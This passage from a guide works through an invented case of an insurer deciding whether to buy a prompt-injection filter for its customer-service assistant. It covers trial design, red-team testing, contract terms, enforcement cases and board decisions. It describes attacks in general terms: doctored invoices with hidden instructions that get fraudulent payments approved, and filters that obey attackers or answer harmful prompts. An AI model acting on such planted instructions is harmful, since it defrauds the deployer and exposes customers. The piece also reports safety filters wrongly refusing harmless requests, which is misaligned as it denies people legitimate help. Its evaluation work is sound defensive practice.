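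In the invented case, the seller's underwriter never tested the filter. It relied on a questionnaire, the SOC 2 report and the seller's one-page test summary. The insurer evaluating the filter already has the report and the summary, so it does not count the seller's policy as further evidence that the filter works.

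## Running a trial before committing

None of the seller's documents shows how its filter would handle the insurance company's own messages, so the insurer runs a trial before it signs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, offers a useful template. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out five steps for checking whether safeguards against misuse work. AISI wrote them for the companies that build the most advanced models, but a buyer can adapt them:

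| AISI's step | What the insurer does |
|---|---|
| State what the safeguards must achieve | Writes pass marks and describes the attackers it expects |
| List the safeguards | Describes the whole set-up, including the filter, the assistant's own refusals and the people who approve payments |
| Gather evidence | Tests the filter on its own messages and brings in outside testers |
| Plan to reassess | Lists the changes that would require a new test |
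| Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough | Scores the results and asks someone outside the project to criticise the conclusion |

AISI said that it expected to update the principles, but AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026 shows no newer version.

### Pass marks and sample sizes

The insurer writes down its pass marks before anyone runs the filter, and both sides sign and date them. After a disappointing score, it is easy to find reasons why a lower mark would have been fair.

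A sensible pass mark depends on how many messages the trial uses. The insurer can find that number by turning round the formula for the margin of error, with the more exact 1.96 in place of 2:

**Messages needed = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ margin²**

To measure a detection rate near 90% to within 3 percentage points, the insurer needs 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.03², or about 384 malicious messages. To measure a false alarm rate near 1% to within 0.3 points, it needs 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.003², or about 4,200 ordinary messages. Halving either margin would require four times as many messages.

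As with the milestone for the planned feature, the insurer sets each mark a little below the seller's claim, so that bad luck rarely fails a good filter and a clearly worse one rarely passes. Half of the 384 malicious messages are documents with hidden instructions, which get a mark of their own. These marks, like the rest of the case, are invented:

| Measure | Pass mark | Chance of passing if the claim is true | Chance of passing if the filter is worse |
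|---|---|---|---|
| All malicious messages caught | At least 338 of 384 | 91% | 5%, if it really catches 85% |
| Doctored documents caught | At least 163 of 192 | 99% | 5%, if it really catches 80% |
| Ordinary messages wrongly flagged | At most 52 of 4,200 | 94% | 9%, if it really flags 1.5% |

The insurer also sets two requirements that don't require statistical analysis. The filter must check 99 out of 100 messages within 0.3 seconds, and no outside tester may get a fraudulent payment approved with less than 20 hours of work.

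Even with a sample of this size, the margin of error can be wider than 3 points. If the insurer made its 384 messages by rewording 40 originals, versions of the same original would give similar results, and the real margin could be about 7 points. The margin is also wider for part of the sample than for the whole. It is about 4 points for the 192 doctored documents, and would be about 13 for a rarer kind of message with only 20 examples.

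Ordinary messages have the same problem. If 50,000 of the insurer's million daily messages contain a claim or an invoice, a random sample of 4,200 would include only about 210 of them, too few to measure a 1% false alarm rate. False alarms on claims are the most expensive to handle, so the insurer draws another 4,200 messages from claims alone.

Labelling mistakes matter most when the false alarm rate is low. If a filter flags 42 of 4,200 messages that staff labelled as ordinary, its measured false alarm rate is 1%. If 10 of those 42 turn out to be real attacks, the true rate is closer to 0.8%, so someone should recheck every flagged message.

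### Collecting cases and keeping some back

The insurer gathers 480 malicious messages. Some come from its fraud files and the assistant's records, with customers' details removed. Staff make others by hiding instructions in copies of real invoices. Two people label each message separately and discuss any disagreement.

Using an AI model to write the test messages is quicker but can distort the result. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 products and AI models used as filters. A model from the French company Mistral initially caught 97% of harmful messages, but another Mistral model had written some of them, so the researchers had a different model reword those. The Mistral filter's score then fell to 94%, while the other filters' scores hardly changed. A buyer who uses AI to write test cases should therefore choose a model unrelated to the one inside the product.

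The insurer gives the seller 96 of its messages so that the seller's engineers can adjust the settings, and keeps the other 384 for scoring. Variations on one attack must all go into the same group, or the seller could learn the held-back cases from their near-copies.

The insurer asks to run the filter on its own machines so that the seller can't read the held-back messages during scoring. If that isn't possible, the insurer can send them once, at the end, mixed into ordinary traffic.

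### Running the filter silently

For 30 days the filter runs in what engineers call shadow mode. It receives a copy of every message and records what it would have done, while the assistant carries on as before, so customers notice nothing. A month includes weekends and perhaps a storm that brings in thousands of claims at once. The insurer draws 140 messages at random each day, which gives it the 4,200 ordinary messages.

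The trial should place the filter where it would be in use, because the surrounding text can change its verdict. Many assistants look up documents and attach them to a customer's question before the model answers. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) reports that adding such documents changed the verdicts of filters on incoming messages in 10.9% of cases on average, and that most of the changes were from right to wrong. A filter tested only on questions without documents might do worse once the insurer's assistant attaches a 30-page policy.

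A silent run is a good way to measure false alarms, delay and workload. Staff can also check a sample of the alarms to estimate how common attacks are. In the invented trial, they check 500 alarms and find 40 real attacks, which fits the earlier assumption that 1 message in 1,000 is malicious.

But the silent run reveals almost nothing about missed attacks. If the filter misses 100 malicious messages a day, they are scattered among the about 989,000 messages it passed. Someone who read 4,200 of those would probably find none. The insurer has to plant attacks itself to measure the detection rate.

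### Letting outside testers adapt

Because the 384 messages are a fixed set, the insurer also needs an adaptive test. It hires the testing firm that quoted $60,000 for three weeks. The firm's testers attack a complete copy of the assistant and filter, with real payments disabled. They can see the filter's scores and try as often as they like.

The firm records the number of successful attacks and how many hours each one took. It also repeats the attacks without the filter, because the buyer can't otherwise tell how much the filter adds. Anthropic published a similar comparison for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. According to VentureBeat, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without added safeguards and 57.1% with them. A buyer who heard only about the improvement might not realize that most persistent attackers still succeeded.

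In the hypothetical trial, no tester extracts another customer's details in 40 hours of trying. One tester gets a doctored invoice paid after six hours, short of the 20-hour mark. Once testers know the trick, they can repeat it in minutes.

### Comparing the filter with the alternatives

The insurer could spend its $600,000 on something else, so it runs the same messages through three alternatives.

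A trial needs to compare the filter with leaving the assistant as it is, because the model inside the assistant already refuses some attacks and the filter can get the credit for those refusals. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two by counting the filter's standard refusal message apart from refusals the model wrote itself. In tests with disguised text requests, the filter accounted for only 41% to 45% of the refusals.

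When the harmful requests arrived as pictures, two set-ups looked almost equally safe, with one refusing 100 out of 100 and the other 91. In the first, a filter that could read pictures made 99 of the refusals. In the second, the model made all 91 itself, because the filter was text-only and never received the pictures. An insurer that accepts photographs of invoices could easily pay for a text-only filter without noticing that it doesn't check them.

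The next alternative is to make better use of the model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic found that written safety instructions improved how Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests in its own chat service. Adding similar instructions to the insurer's assistant would take a few days of staff time. Built-in safeguards can be very good at refusing openly harmful requests. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a review of Anthropic's results for an older model, reports a success rate of 99.78% on clear violations and a refusal rate of 0.23% on harmless requests. An invoice with a hidden instruction is a different kind of attack, so the insurer cannot assume the same success rate against it.

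The insurer also tries a free, downloadable filter. One such filter, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, caught 94.9% of harmful messages with no false alarms in a published test by Waibl and colleagues. Computing cost $0.004 to $0.129 per 1,000 messages. For a million messages a day, that is roughly $1,500 to $47,000 a year, plus the cost of engineers to maintain it.

The test contained only 300 harmless messages, so the true false alarm rate could be as high as 1% despite the result of zero. For the insurer, that would be about 10,000 false alarms a day. All 300 messages were also plainly harmless, so the test didn't measure false alarms on borderline ones. *Exstill* (2026) reports a developer's own test against competing filters, in which two smaller versions of Qwen3Guard and a filter from OpenAI wrongly flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of harmless material.

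The results for Google's ShieldGemma filters depended even more clearly on the messages tested. The filters blocked far too much in *TRACE*, but in Young's study the larger of the two let through about two thirds of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged only 4% of harmless ones. Published rankings can help the insurer choose a free filter to try, but the insurer still has to test that filter on its own cases.

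A company could also ask a general-purpose AI model whether each message is harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) found that this simple method beat five commercial filters. Waibl and colleagues later found that general models did better against jailbreaks, but that two specialised products were much better at spotting prompt injection, the insurer's main worry.

The invented trial gives these results:

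| Option | Malicious messages the assistant acted on, out of 384 | Ordinary messages refused or flagged, out of 4,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 38 | 4 |
| Add safety instructions | 23 | 8 |
| Free filter | 15 | 235 |
| Seller's filter | 8 | 50 |

The seller's filter caught 342 of the 384 malicious messages, or 89%, so it passes the overall mark. But the assistant would have resisted most of those without the filter. The filter cut successful attacks by 30, from 38 to 8, and the safety instructions achieved half that reduction at almost no cost. The insurer should use the instructions whether or not it buys the filter, then test whether adding the filter stops enough further attacks to justify buying it.

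The gap in detection between the two filters is less certain. The assistant acted on 11 messages only when it had the free filter and on 4 only when it had the seller's. If the filters were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. The difference in false alarms is far too large to be due to chance. Before rejecting the free filter, the insurer should use the practice messages to raise that filter's threshold until it flags about as many ordinary messages as the seller's does, so that the two detection rates can be compared fairly.

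People should also read a sample of the results, because automatic scoring makes mistakes. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used software that looked for refusal phrases to decide whether a model had answered harmful prompts. One of them read 40 replies the software had counted as answers and found that 6 were safe.

### What the filter costs in use

Buyers pay a licence fee and also accept a delay at every check. The effect of that delay depends on the task. Customers who are used to waiting three seconds for a reply would hardly notice an extra 0.2 seconds, but the same delay adds up to ten seconds for an agent that takes 50 steps with a check at each one. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a filter for AI agents, required a delay of under 100 milliseconds. Models on other companies' servers could not meet that limit consistently, partly because of network delays.

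The insurer also needs to know what happens when the filter stops responding. The assistant could hold every message until the filter is working again, or let them all through unchecked. The testers can find out by switching the filter off in their copy of the system.

Safety filters can also refuse legitimate requests, a drawback that the price rarely reflects. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test, adding a filter raised refusals from 1.2% to 10.8% on 250 harmless prompts. These prompts were designed to look dangerous, such as a question about how to choke an opponent in judo, so the rate in ordinary use would probably be lower. A less strict version of the filter, which passed doubtful prompts to the model and then checked its reply, cut these refusals to 4.0%. However, the model then answered 5.6% of harmful prompts, compared with 2.4% under the stricter filter.

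In the insurer's extra sample of claims messages, the seller's filter wrongly flags 84 of 4,200, or 2%, about twice its rate on all messages. The insurer cannot afford to check every alarm by hand, so it plans to have claims staff check only those on messages that could lead to a payment. Customers whose other messages are flagged would get a request to rephrase or a phone number. On 50,000 claims messages a day, the filter would raise about 1,000 false alarms and 45 real ones. At a minute each, checking them would take about 17 hours a day and, at $30 an hour, cost about $190,000 a year.

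Suppose the seller's engineers also ask for access to the whole customer database, "for context", and for permission to delete suspicious documents. The filter only needs to read each message and its attachments, so the insurer grants only that access, through an account it can switch off. Before the silent run begins, the insurer also asks whether the seller stores the messages or trains on them, and has its privacy lawyers approve the answer.

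A safety tool with wide access can give attackers a way in. The attackers who put malware into LiteLLM got in through a security scanner. A filter that runs on an AI model may also follow instructions in an attacker's messages when it reads them. If the filter can also search the database or delete files, a successful attack on it could do more damage than one on the assistant it protects.

Even a filter with no special permissions can behave unexpectedly. Young found that two of the ten filters in that study sometimes answered harmful prompts instead of judging them, in 11.1% and 13.6% of their responses. The insurer's software should therefore accept only a pass, a block or a flag from the filter, and treat any other output as an alarm. The testers should try to make the filter produce such output.

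### How trials go wrong

A seller may tune its product to the test cases, often with good intentions. A sign of this is a higher score on the practice messages than on the ones the insurer kept back. In the invented trial, the filter catches 99% of the practice messages (95 of 96) but only 89% of the others. The insurer uses only the 89% figure.

Buyers face the most pressure to relax a pass mark when the result is close. The filter catches 182 of the 192 typed attacks but only 160 of the 192 doctored documents, three short of the mark. The seller argues that five of the missed documents should not count because they were blurred scans. They may have been hard to read, but customers send blurred scans, and nobody objected to them before the results came in. A filter that catches 90% of such documents on average would fall short of the mark only about 1% of the time. The insurer records a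 fail. If both sides later agree that the mark was wrong, they can set a new one and test the filter again on new documents.

Ending a trial at a convenient moment has much the same effect as moving the pass mark. If the team checks the score every day and stops as soon as the filter passes, a mediocre filter has many chances to pass by luck. The insurer can fix the number of messages beforehand, or stop when the margin of error is small enough, whatever the score. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that ends tests of AI models on this principle.

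A trial period may also contain no real attacks. A report of clean days with no confirmed or planted attacks is a warning sign, because a switched-off filter could produce the same report.

The model may change during a trial, sometimes without notice. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Fable 5's safeguards switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through some test tasks. Only a separate log recorded the switch, so testers who had not read it would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

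A newer version of a model can be worse on some measures. Waibl and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4, used as a jailbreak filter, raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5.2 but caught fewer attacks (86.4% versus 90.5%). Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

To catch such changes, the insurer records the filter's and the assistant's model versions with every result and sends the same 50 practice messages through the system each morning. If the verdicts suddenly change, the insurer finds out why and, if a model has changed, restarts the scoring.

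### When a full trial is impossible

Some harms are too rare and too serious to measure this way. Suppose the insurer most fears that someone will use the assistant to steal every customer's medical records. To be 95% sure from experience alone that this happens less than once in 100 years, the insurer would need about 300 years without such a theft.

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a 2025 summary of a longer study, describes another approach, in which testers estimate how much work an attacker needs to get past the safeguards. A risk model then estimates how many real attackers would give up, and the company compares the resulting level of risk with a limit it set beforehand.

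Suppose, in a much simpler version with invented figures, that 20 people a year try to steal the records. The filter raises the time an attack takes from two hours to 40 and cuts the share of attackers who persist from half to 1 in 20. Other defences stop 99% of those who persist.

| | People who try each year | Share who persist | Share who get past other defences | Expected thefts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
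| Without the filter | 20 | 50% | 1% | One in 10 years |
| With the filter | 20 | 5% | 1% | One in 100 years |

The estimate of one theft in 100 years is unreliable because the share of people who persist is a guess. If 20% of them kept going, the insurer could expect a theft every 25 years. The calculation is still useful for showing which guesses matter and whether a pessimistic one would change the decision. Multiplying the shares also works only if the defences fail independently, and a stolen administrator's password might defeat all of them at once.

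The 40 hours can fall suddenly if someone publishes a working method, and Nasr and colleagues showed how often determined attackers find one. AISI therefore recommends measuring risk continuously after release, for example by repeating tests or paying outsiders for new jailbreaks. The company decides beforehand what level of risk would make it strengthen the safeguards or restrict the system.

Sometimes the company can limit the danger without measuring it. If the database gave the assistant only the logged-in customer's file, a message that got past the filter and manipulated the assistant could expose at most one person's records. This restriction does not depend on recognising an attack, and an engineer can test it in an afternoon.

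## Setting terms and taking the decision to the board

Any contract should contain the results from the insurer's trial on its own messages instead of the brochure's figures. Many software contracts include a clause under which the written agreement replaces everything the seller said earlier, so any promise from the sales call that matters has to be written in. The insurer drafts its terms before deciding whether to buy, because a refund or an early exit changes how much it would be risking.

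### Terms for a purchase

A warranty is a promise in a contract that a statement is true, and the buyer can claim money if it is false. The insurer's draft, like the rest of the case, is invented:

> The filter, at the version and settings in Schedule 1, will catch at least 338 of 384 new malicious messages and flag no more than 52 of 4,200 ordinary ones. The insurer will supply the messages, and the testing firm named in Schedule 2 will score them.

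These are the pass marks from the trial, set slightly below the seller's claims to allow for bad luck. The seller cannot yet give a similar warranty for doctored documents, because the filter fell short of the pass mark for them in the trial. The insurer could leave documents out of the contract and pay less, or hold back part of the fee until the filter passes.

The seller will probably object to several of the insurer's other requests:

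| What the insurer asks for | Why the seller resists | What the insurer can accept |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for every loss after a missed attack | One incident could cost more than the customer will ever pay in fees | A refund when the filter fails an agreed test, and higher damages if the seller leaks data or misreports a result |
| No change of AI model without the insurer's consent | It has to fix weaknesses for all its customers at once | 30 days' notice of planned changes, and a new test within two weeks of an urgent one |
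| Outside testers may attack the filter at any time | Tests can disrupt the service, and the findings could help attackers | Two tests a year on a separate copy, under a confidentiality agreement |
| $120,000 of the fee held back until the filter learns from new attacks | It needs the cash to build the feature | A neutral third party holds the money until the milestone date |
| A right to leave at any time | Long contracts make its income predictable | A right to leave after listed events, with a refund of unused fees |

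The list of events should include a test failure that the seller does not fix within 30 days, a refusal to admit the testers, a serious security breach, and the sale of the company.

Damages are usually the hardest term to negotiate. Sellers often limit them to one year's fees, which here would cover $600,000 of a $5 million incident. A limit of three years' fees would cover $1.8 million, but if one new attack hit all 41 customers on the same terms, the seller could owe about $74 million. A small company could not pay that, so above some level a higher limit gives the insurer no more protection. Paying quarterly is a more practical protection, because the insurer would never have more than $150,000 in fees at risk if the seller collapsed.

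Cleary Gottlieb recommends that contracts also bar a vendor from training its models on the customer's data and let the customer audit the vendor's systems and security. The firm warns that vendors often build other companies' AI into their products without telling customers, and that adding AI to an existing service may not reopen the contract. The insurer's contract should therefore define any new AI component as a product change that requires notice and a test.

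### Terms for a stake

An investor who pays in stages still needs to know that the claims behind the first payment are true. Investment contracts deal with this through representations, which are statements of fact by the company. An investor could ask the company to list every test of its product in the past two years, including the failures, and to state which version was tested, who tested it and what help people gave the product during the test.

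The last item matters because of companies like Presto, which sold software for taking orders at drive-through restaurants and told investors that it eliminated human order taking. According to *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, people had to enter every order taken by the first version of Presto's own technology. Most of them worked in the Philippines and India. Presto advertised "non-intervention" rates above 95%, but these counted only interventions by the restaurant's staff. In January 2023 a Presto executive complained internally that the AI was "doing NONE of the work".

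Presto had also reported rates for units that ran on another company's technology, using figures that the supplier provided and Presto had not verified. A good representation would therefore state who owns the technology and who measured each rate. Ordinary due diligence uncovered some of Presto's weaknesses. In December 2022 an asset manager who had studied the company warned it to be open about having only one commercial deployment of the product and no patented technology.

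Founders reasonably refuse to promise that their product has no unknown weaknesses. The investor can accept the qualifier "as far as the company knows" on that promise, but not on statements about the company's own test results, because the company can check those.

Any damages paid to a minority investor would come out of a company it partly owns, and the company may already have spent the investment. A right to withhold the second payment, or to receive extra shares if a representation proves false, may be worth more than a right to sue. An acquirer can leave part of the price with a third party for a year or two and claim against that money.

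Information rights let an investor monitor the company after investing. The investor might ask for quarterly scores on a fixed private test, the full report from every outside tester, and prompt notice of security incidents, letters from regulators or the loss of access to an important model. Start-ups may resist because reports take time to prepare and can leak secrets. A one-page quarterly report, with the full test reports available to read but not to copy, would be a fair compromise.

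### How far the law helps afterwards

US authorities have acted against several companies over false claims about AI, but these cases mostly punish the seller or restrict its future claims. A buyer cannot sue under the FTC Act, the federal law against deceptive business practices, so the buyer must rely on the FTC to bring a case.

In January 2025 the FTC finalised an order against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software. The agency had alleged that the company lacked evidence for its claims that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and no gender or racial bias. IntelliVision had also advertised that it trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*. The company may no longer make claims about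 accuracy or bias without competent and reliable testing. The order lasts 20 years, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*.

In the same month, the SEC ordered Presto to stop violating securities law. It imposed no fine after considering the company's financial condition. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. Nasdaq had already delisted its shares.

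Prosecutors can seek prison sentences. The former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising technology company, pleaded guilty and received a prison sentence of a year and a day, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In a separate case, the SEC alleged that Kubient claimed in its share offering that its AI tool prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products, although the company had analysed no actual data.

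Two better-known prosecutions have produced charges and pleas of not guilty:

- **Nate** raised $40 million for a shopping app that was supposed to complete purchases with AI, as CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI* reports. Prosecutors allege that call-centre workers in the Philippines did the work, and the indictment puts the app's automation rate at "effectively zero", according to Inside Retail's *Nate CEO charged with fraud, used human workers instead of AI*. The founder, Albert Saniger, denied the charges in December 2025 (MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025)).
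- **AllHere** built a chatbot for schools in Los Angeles. The U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024) announced charges that its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, had inflated the company's finances. The case is about money, not how well the chatbot worked. Education Week (2026) reported in March that Smith-Griffin had pleaded not guilty.

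AllHere's customer had little protection from any of this. The school district had paid $3 million and dropped the company about three months after unveiling the chatbot, Fortune (2026) reports. AllHere then went bankrupt, months before the charges. According to the indictment, an investor on a video call with a consultant received an email, apparently from that consultant, about contracts that did not exist. The consultant denied sending it, Gizmodo's *Another Forbes 30 Under 30 CEO Is Indicted for Fraud* reports, and prosecutors allege that Smith-Griffin had set up a fake address. Buyers and investors should find a referee's contact details themselves.

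### Has US enforcement weakened?

Federal enforcement against companies has fallen overall. The SEC brought 56 actions against public companies and their subsidiaries in the 2025 fiscal year, but only 4 began after its leadership changed in January. *Trump administration has dropped or reversed 205 corporate enforcement cases* (Jaeger, 2026) reports a count by the campaign group Public Citizen that covers all kinds of corporate cases, not just those about AI.

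The FTC has also cancelled one of its own AI orders. In 2024 it banned Rytr, which sells AI writing tools, from offering any service that generates reviews or testimonials. It had argued that Rytr's review tool was likely to be used only to produce fake reviews, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the agency to look for orders that unduly burden AI innovation. The FTC set aside the Rytr order that December, after concluding that the facts alleged did not show a violation of the law (Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*).

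The FTC's decision to drop its order against Rytr is limited evidence that it is retreating from cases against AI sellers. Rytr's case was about what customers might do with a tool, while a seller that invents a detection rate deceives the customer directly. The FTC said at the time that it would still pursue companies that mislead consumers about what their AI can do (Wiggin and Dana, *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) counts more than a dozen FTC cases about exaggerated or invented AI capabilities in 2025. The cases against Nate's founder also began under the current administration, in April 2025 (Leiva, Kernisky and Magee, 2025). State authorities can act too, as Texas did over Pieces' error rates.

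A lawsuit of its own is therefore the buyer's more dependable remedy, and a precise warranty makes that lawsuit much easier to win.

The position is similar in Europe. In England and Wales, a business that signs a contract because of a false statement can claim damages under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, unless the seller proves it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. A seller with a sound test report could rely on that defence even if the filter later performed poorly. UK regulations from 2008 also make misleading advertising to businesses an offence. A 2006 EU directive requires member states to have effective ways of stopping such advertising, but the buyer's compensation depends mainly on national law. The strongest consumer protections in the UK and the EU do not cover an insurance company buying software.

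### What directors owe

Directors' duties depend on where the company is incorporated. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, directors must inform themselves before a decision and act honestly in the company's interest. If they do both, courts usually won't hold them liable for a decision that turns out badly. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert, provided that they reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence and that the company chose the expert with reasonable care. Directors therefore don't need to check a proof or recalculate a margin of error themselves, but they should know who did, why that person was qualified and who paid for the work.

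Directors also have to oversee what happens after the decision. Under a line of cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996, they must make a good-faith effort to have a system that reports serious risks to them, and must not ignore its warnings. In *Check Engine Light*, a 2026 Freshfields podcast, the securities lawyer Doru Gavril explains that the system does not have to be the best available. Gavril suggests a ten-minute briefing every six or twelve months, and thinks a board that only listens no longer meets the standard.

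The *Caremark* court called this kind of claim possibly the hardest in company law to win. Gavril believes it has become significantly easier to win in the past ten years, and adds that Nevada and Texas may be more lenient.

The insurer's directors now know from the trial that their assistant acted on 38 of 384 malicious messages. They can reject the filter, but they should consider another response before deciding to leave the assistant as it is.

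Under the Companies Act 2006, UK directors must use reasonable care, skill and diligence. Each director must apply the knowledge expected of anyone in the role, plus any further knowledge they have, so a former software engineer on the board has to meet a higher standard when assessing an AI safety product. Many Delaware companies excuse their directors in advance from paying damages for carelessness, but a UK company cannot do so, although it can buy them insurance.

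### Ten questions for the board to ask

| Question | A good answer sounds like | A bad answer sounds like |
|---|---|---|
| What will this do for us? | "In our trial, it cut successful attacks from 38 to 8." | "It will make our AI safe." |
| Who checked the evidence, and who paid them? | "An engineer and a testing firm. We chose and paid both." | "The seller's chief scientist took us through it." |
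| Which test did it fail? | "Doctored documents. It missed 32 of 192." | "Nothing worth mentioning." |
| What could a patient attacker still do? | "Get a false invoice paid after about six hours of work." | "Nobody will get through." |
| What happens to honest customers it flags? | "About 1,000 a day wait for claims staff. We ask the rest to rephrase or phone." | "It's only 1%." |
| What is the cheapest alternative? | "Safety instructions, which gave half the benefit for a few days' work." | "There is nothing else like it." |
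| Where does the estimate of reduced risk come from? | "Partly from guesswork. Here is the figure at which our advice changes." | "The model calculated it." |
| What happens when the seller changes its AI model? | "We get notice and a new test, and we can leave if it fails." | "Updates are automatic." |
| What do we get back if the claims are false? | "Unused fees and limited damages. We bear the rest." | "We can always sue." |
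| How will we learn that it has stopped working? | "The head of security tests it monthly and must report a failure to us within a week." | "We would hear about it." |

A manager who gives a bad answer may simply not have prepared for the question. The board can postpone the vote and ask for a better answer in writing.

### The final calculation

The insurer's managers estimate that, without the filter, there is a 30% chance each year of an incident that costs $5 million. They think the filter would cut that to 10%. Checking alarms takes a minute each and costs $30 an hour. All these figures are invented. The board can use this formula:

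**Yearly gain = (fall in the chance of an incident × cost of the incident) − licence fee − cost of checking alarms**

Cutting the risk by 20 percentage points is worth 20% of $5 million, or $1 million a year. At a false alarm rate of 1%, checking costs about $2 million, and the $600,000 fee raises the total to about $2.6 million. The insurer would lose about $1.6 million a year, so the purchase isn't worthwhile. Even a perfect filter would lose money at that cost, because removing the whole 30% risk would save only $1.5 million.

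At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, checking costs about $350,000 and the total is $0.95 million. The filter then gains the insurer about $50,000 a year, which makes the answer a narrow yes. A small error in the estimated risk would reverse it:

| Yearly chance of an incident with the filter | Value of the reduction | Result at 0.1% false alarms | Result at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.25 million | +$0.30 million | −$1.34 million |
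| 10% | $1.00 million | +$0.05 million | −$1.59 million |
| 15% | $0.75 million | −$0.20 million | −$1.84 million |
| 20% | $0.50 million | −$0.45 million | −$2.09 million |

The answer changes from yes to no if the remaining yearly risk is above about 11%, and nobody can estimate that risk so precisely from a 30-day trial.

The safety instructions further weaken the case for the filter. In the trial, they achieved half of the filter's reduction in successful attacks. If they also achieved half of its reduction in yearly risk, they would bring that risk down to 20%. The filter would then remove only another 10 percentage points, worth $500,000, which is less than its licence fee.

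The seller might offer to reach 0.1% by raising the filter's threshold. But in the earlier example of three settings, the filter caught only 70% of malicious messages at that rate. If the reduction in risk shrank in proportion, it would be worth about $780,000, less than the $910,000 cost. The insurer needs a filter that reaches 0.1% and still catches 90% of malicious messages.

Under the cheaper plan from the trial, staff check only the alarms that could lead to a payment. This costs $190,000 a year, or $790,000 with the fee, and seems to leave a gain of $210,000. But the filter would wrongly flag about 11,000 other messages a day, and the gain would disappear if each one cost the insurer just over 5 cents. At $5 a call, that would happen if about 1 in 100 of the affected customers phoned.

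A board may sensibly pay more than the average saving to avoid a loss that could ruin the company. But an established insurer can survive a $5 million incident, so the board in this case has little reason to pay extra.

### The board paper

The paper should fit on one page, with the decision first. The insurer's is invented:

| | Safety filter for the customer-service assistant |
|---|---|
| **Recommendation** | Do not buy the filter at present. Add safety instructions to the assistant this week, and have a person approve every payment based on an uploaded invoice. |
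| **The problem** | The assistant acted on 38 of 384 malicious test messages. |
| **What the filter did** | It cut the 38 to 8, but failed our test on doctored documents and wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary messages. |
| **Who checked** | Our staff scored the trial. A testing firm that we chose and paid attacked the system for three weeks. An outside engineer checked the seller's proof, which covers how messages travel and not whether the filter judges them correctly. |
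| **Cost and benefit** | About $2.6 million a year to prevent losses of about $1 million. |
| **What we don't know** | How much the filter would reduce the yearly risk once the safety instructions are in place. |
| **What would change our advice** | A new version that flags no more than 0.1% of ordinary messages, still catches 90% of malicious ones and passes the document test, plus evidence that it removes at least 19 points of yearly risk beyond what the instructions achieve. A lower fee would reduce that figure. |
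| **Next report** | The head of security will repeat the tests with the instructions in place and report in three months, or within a week of any successful attack. |
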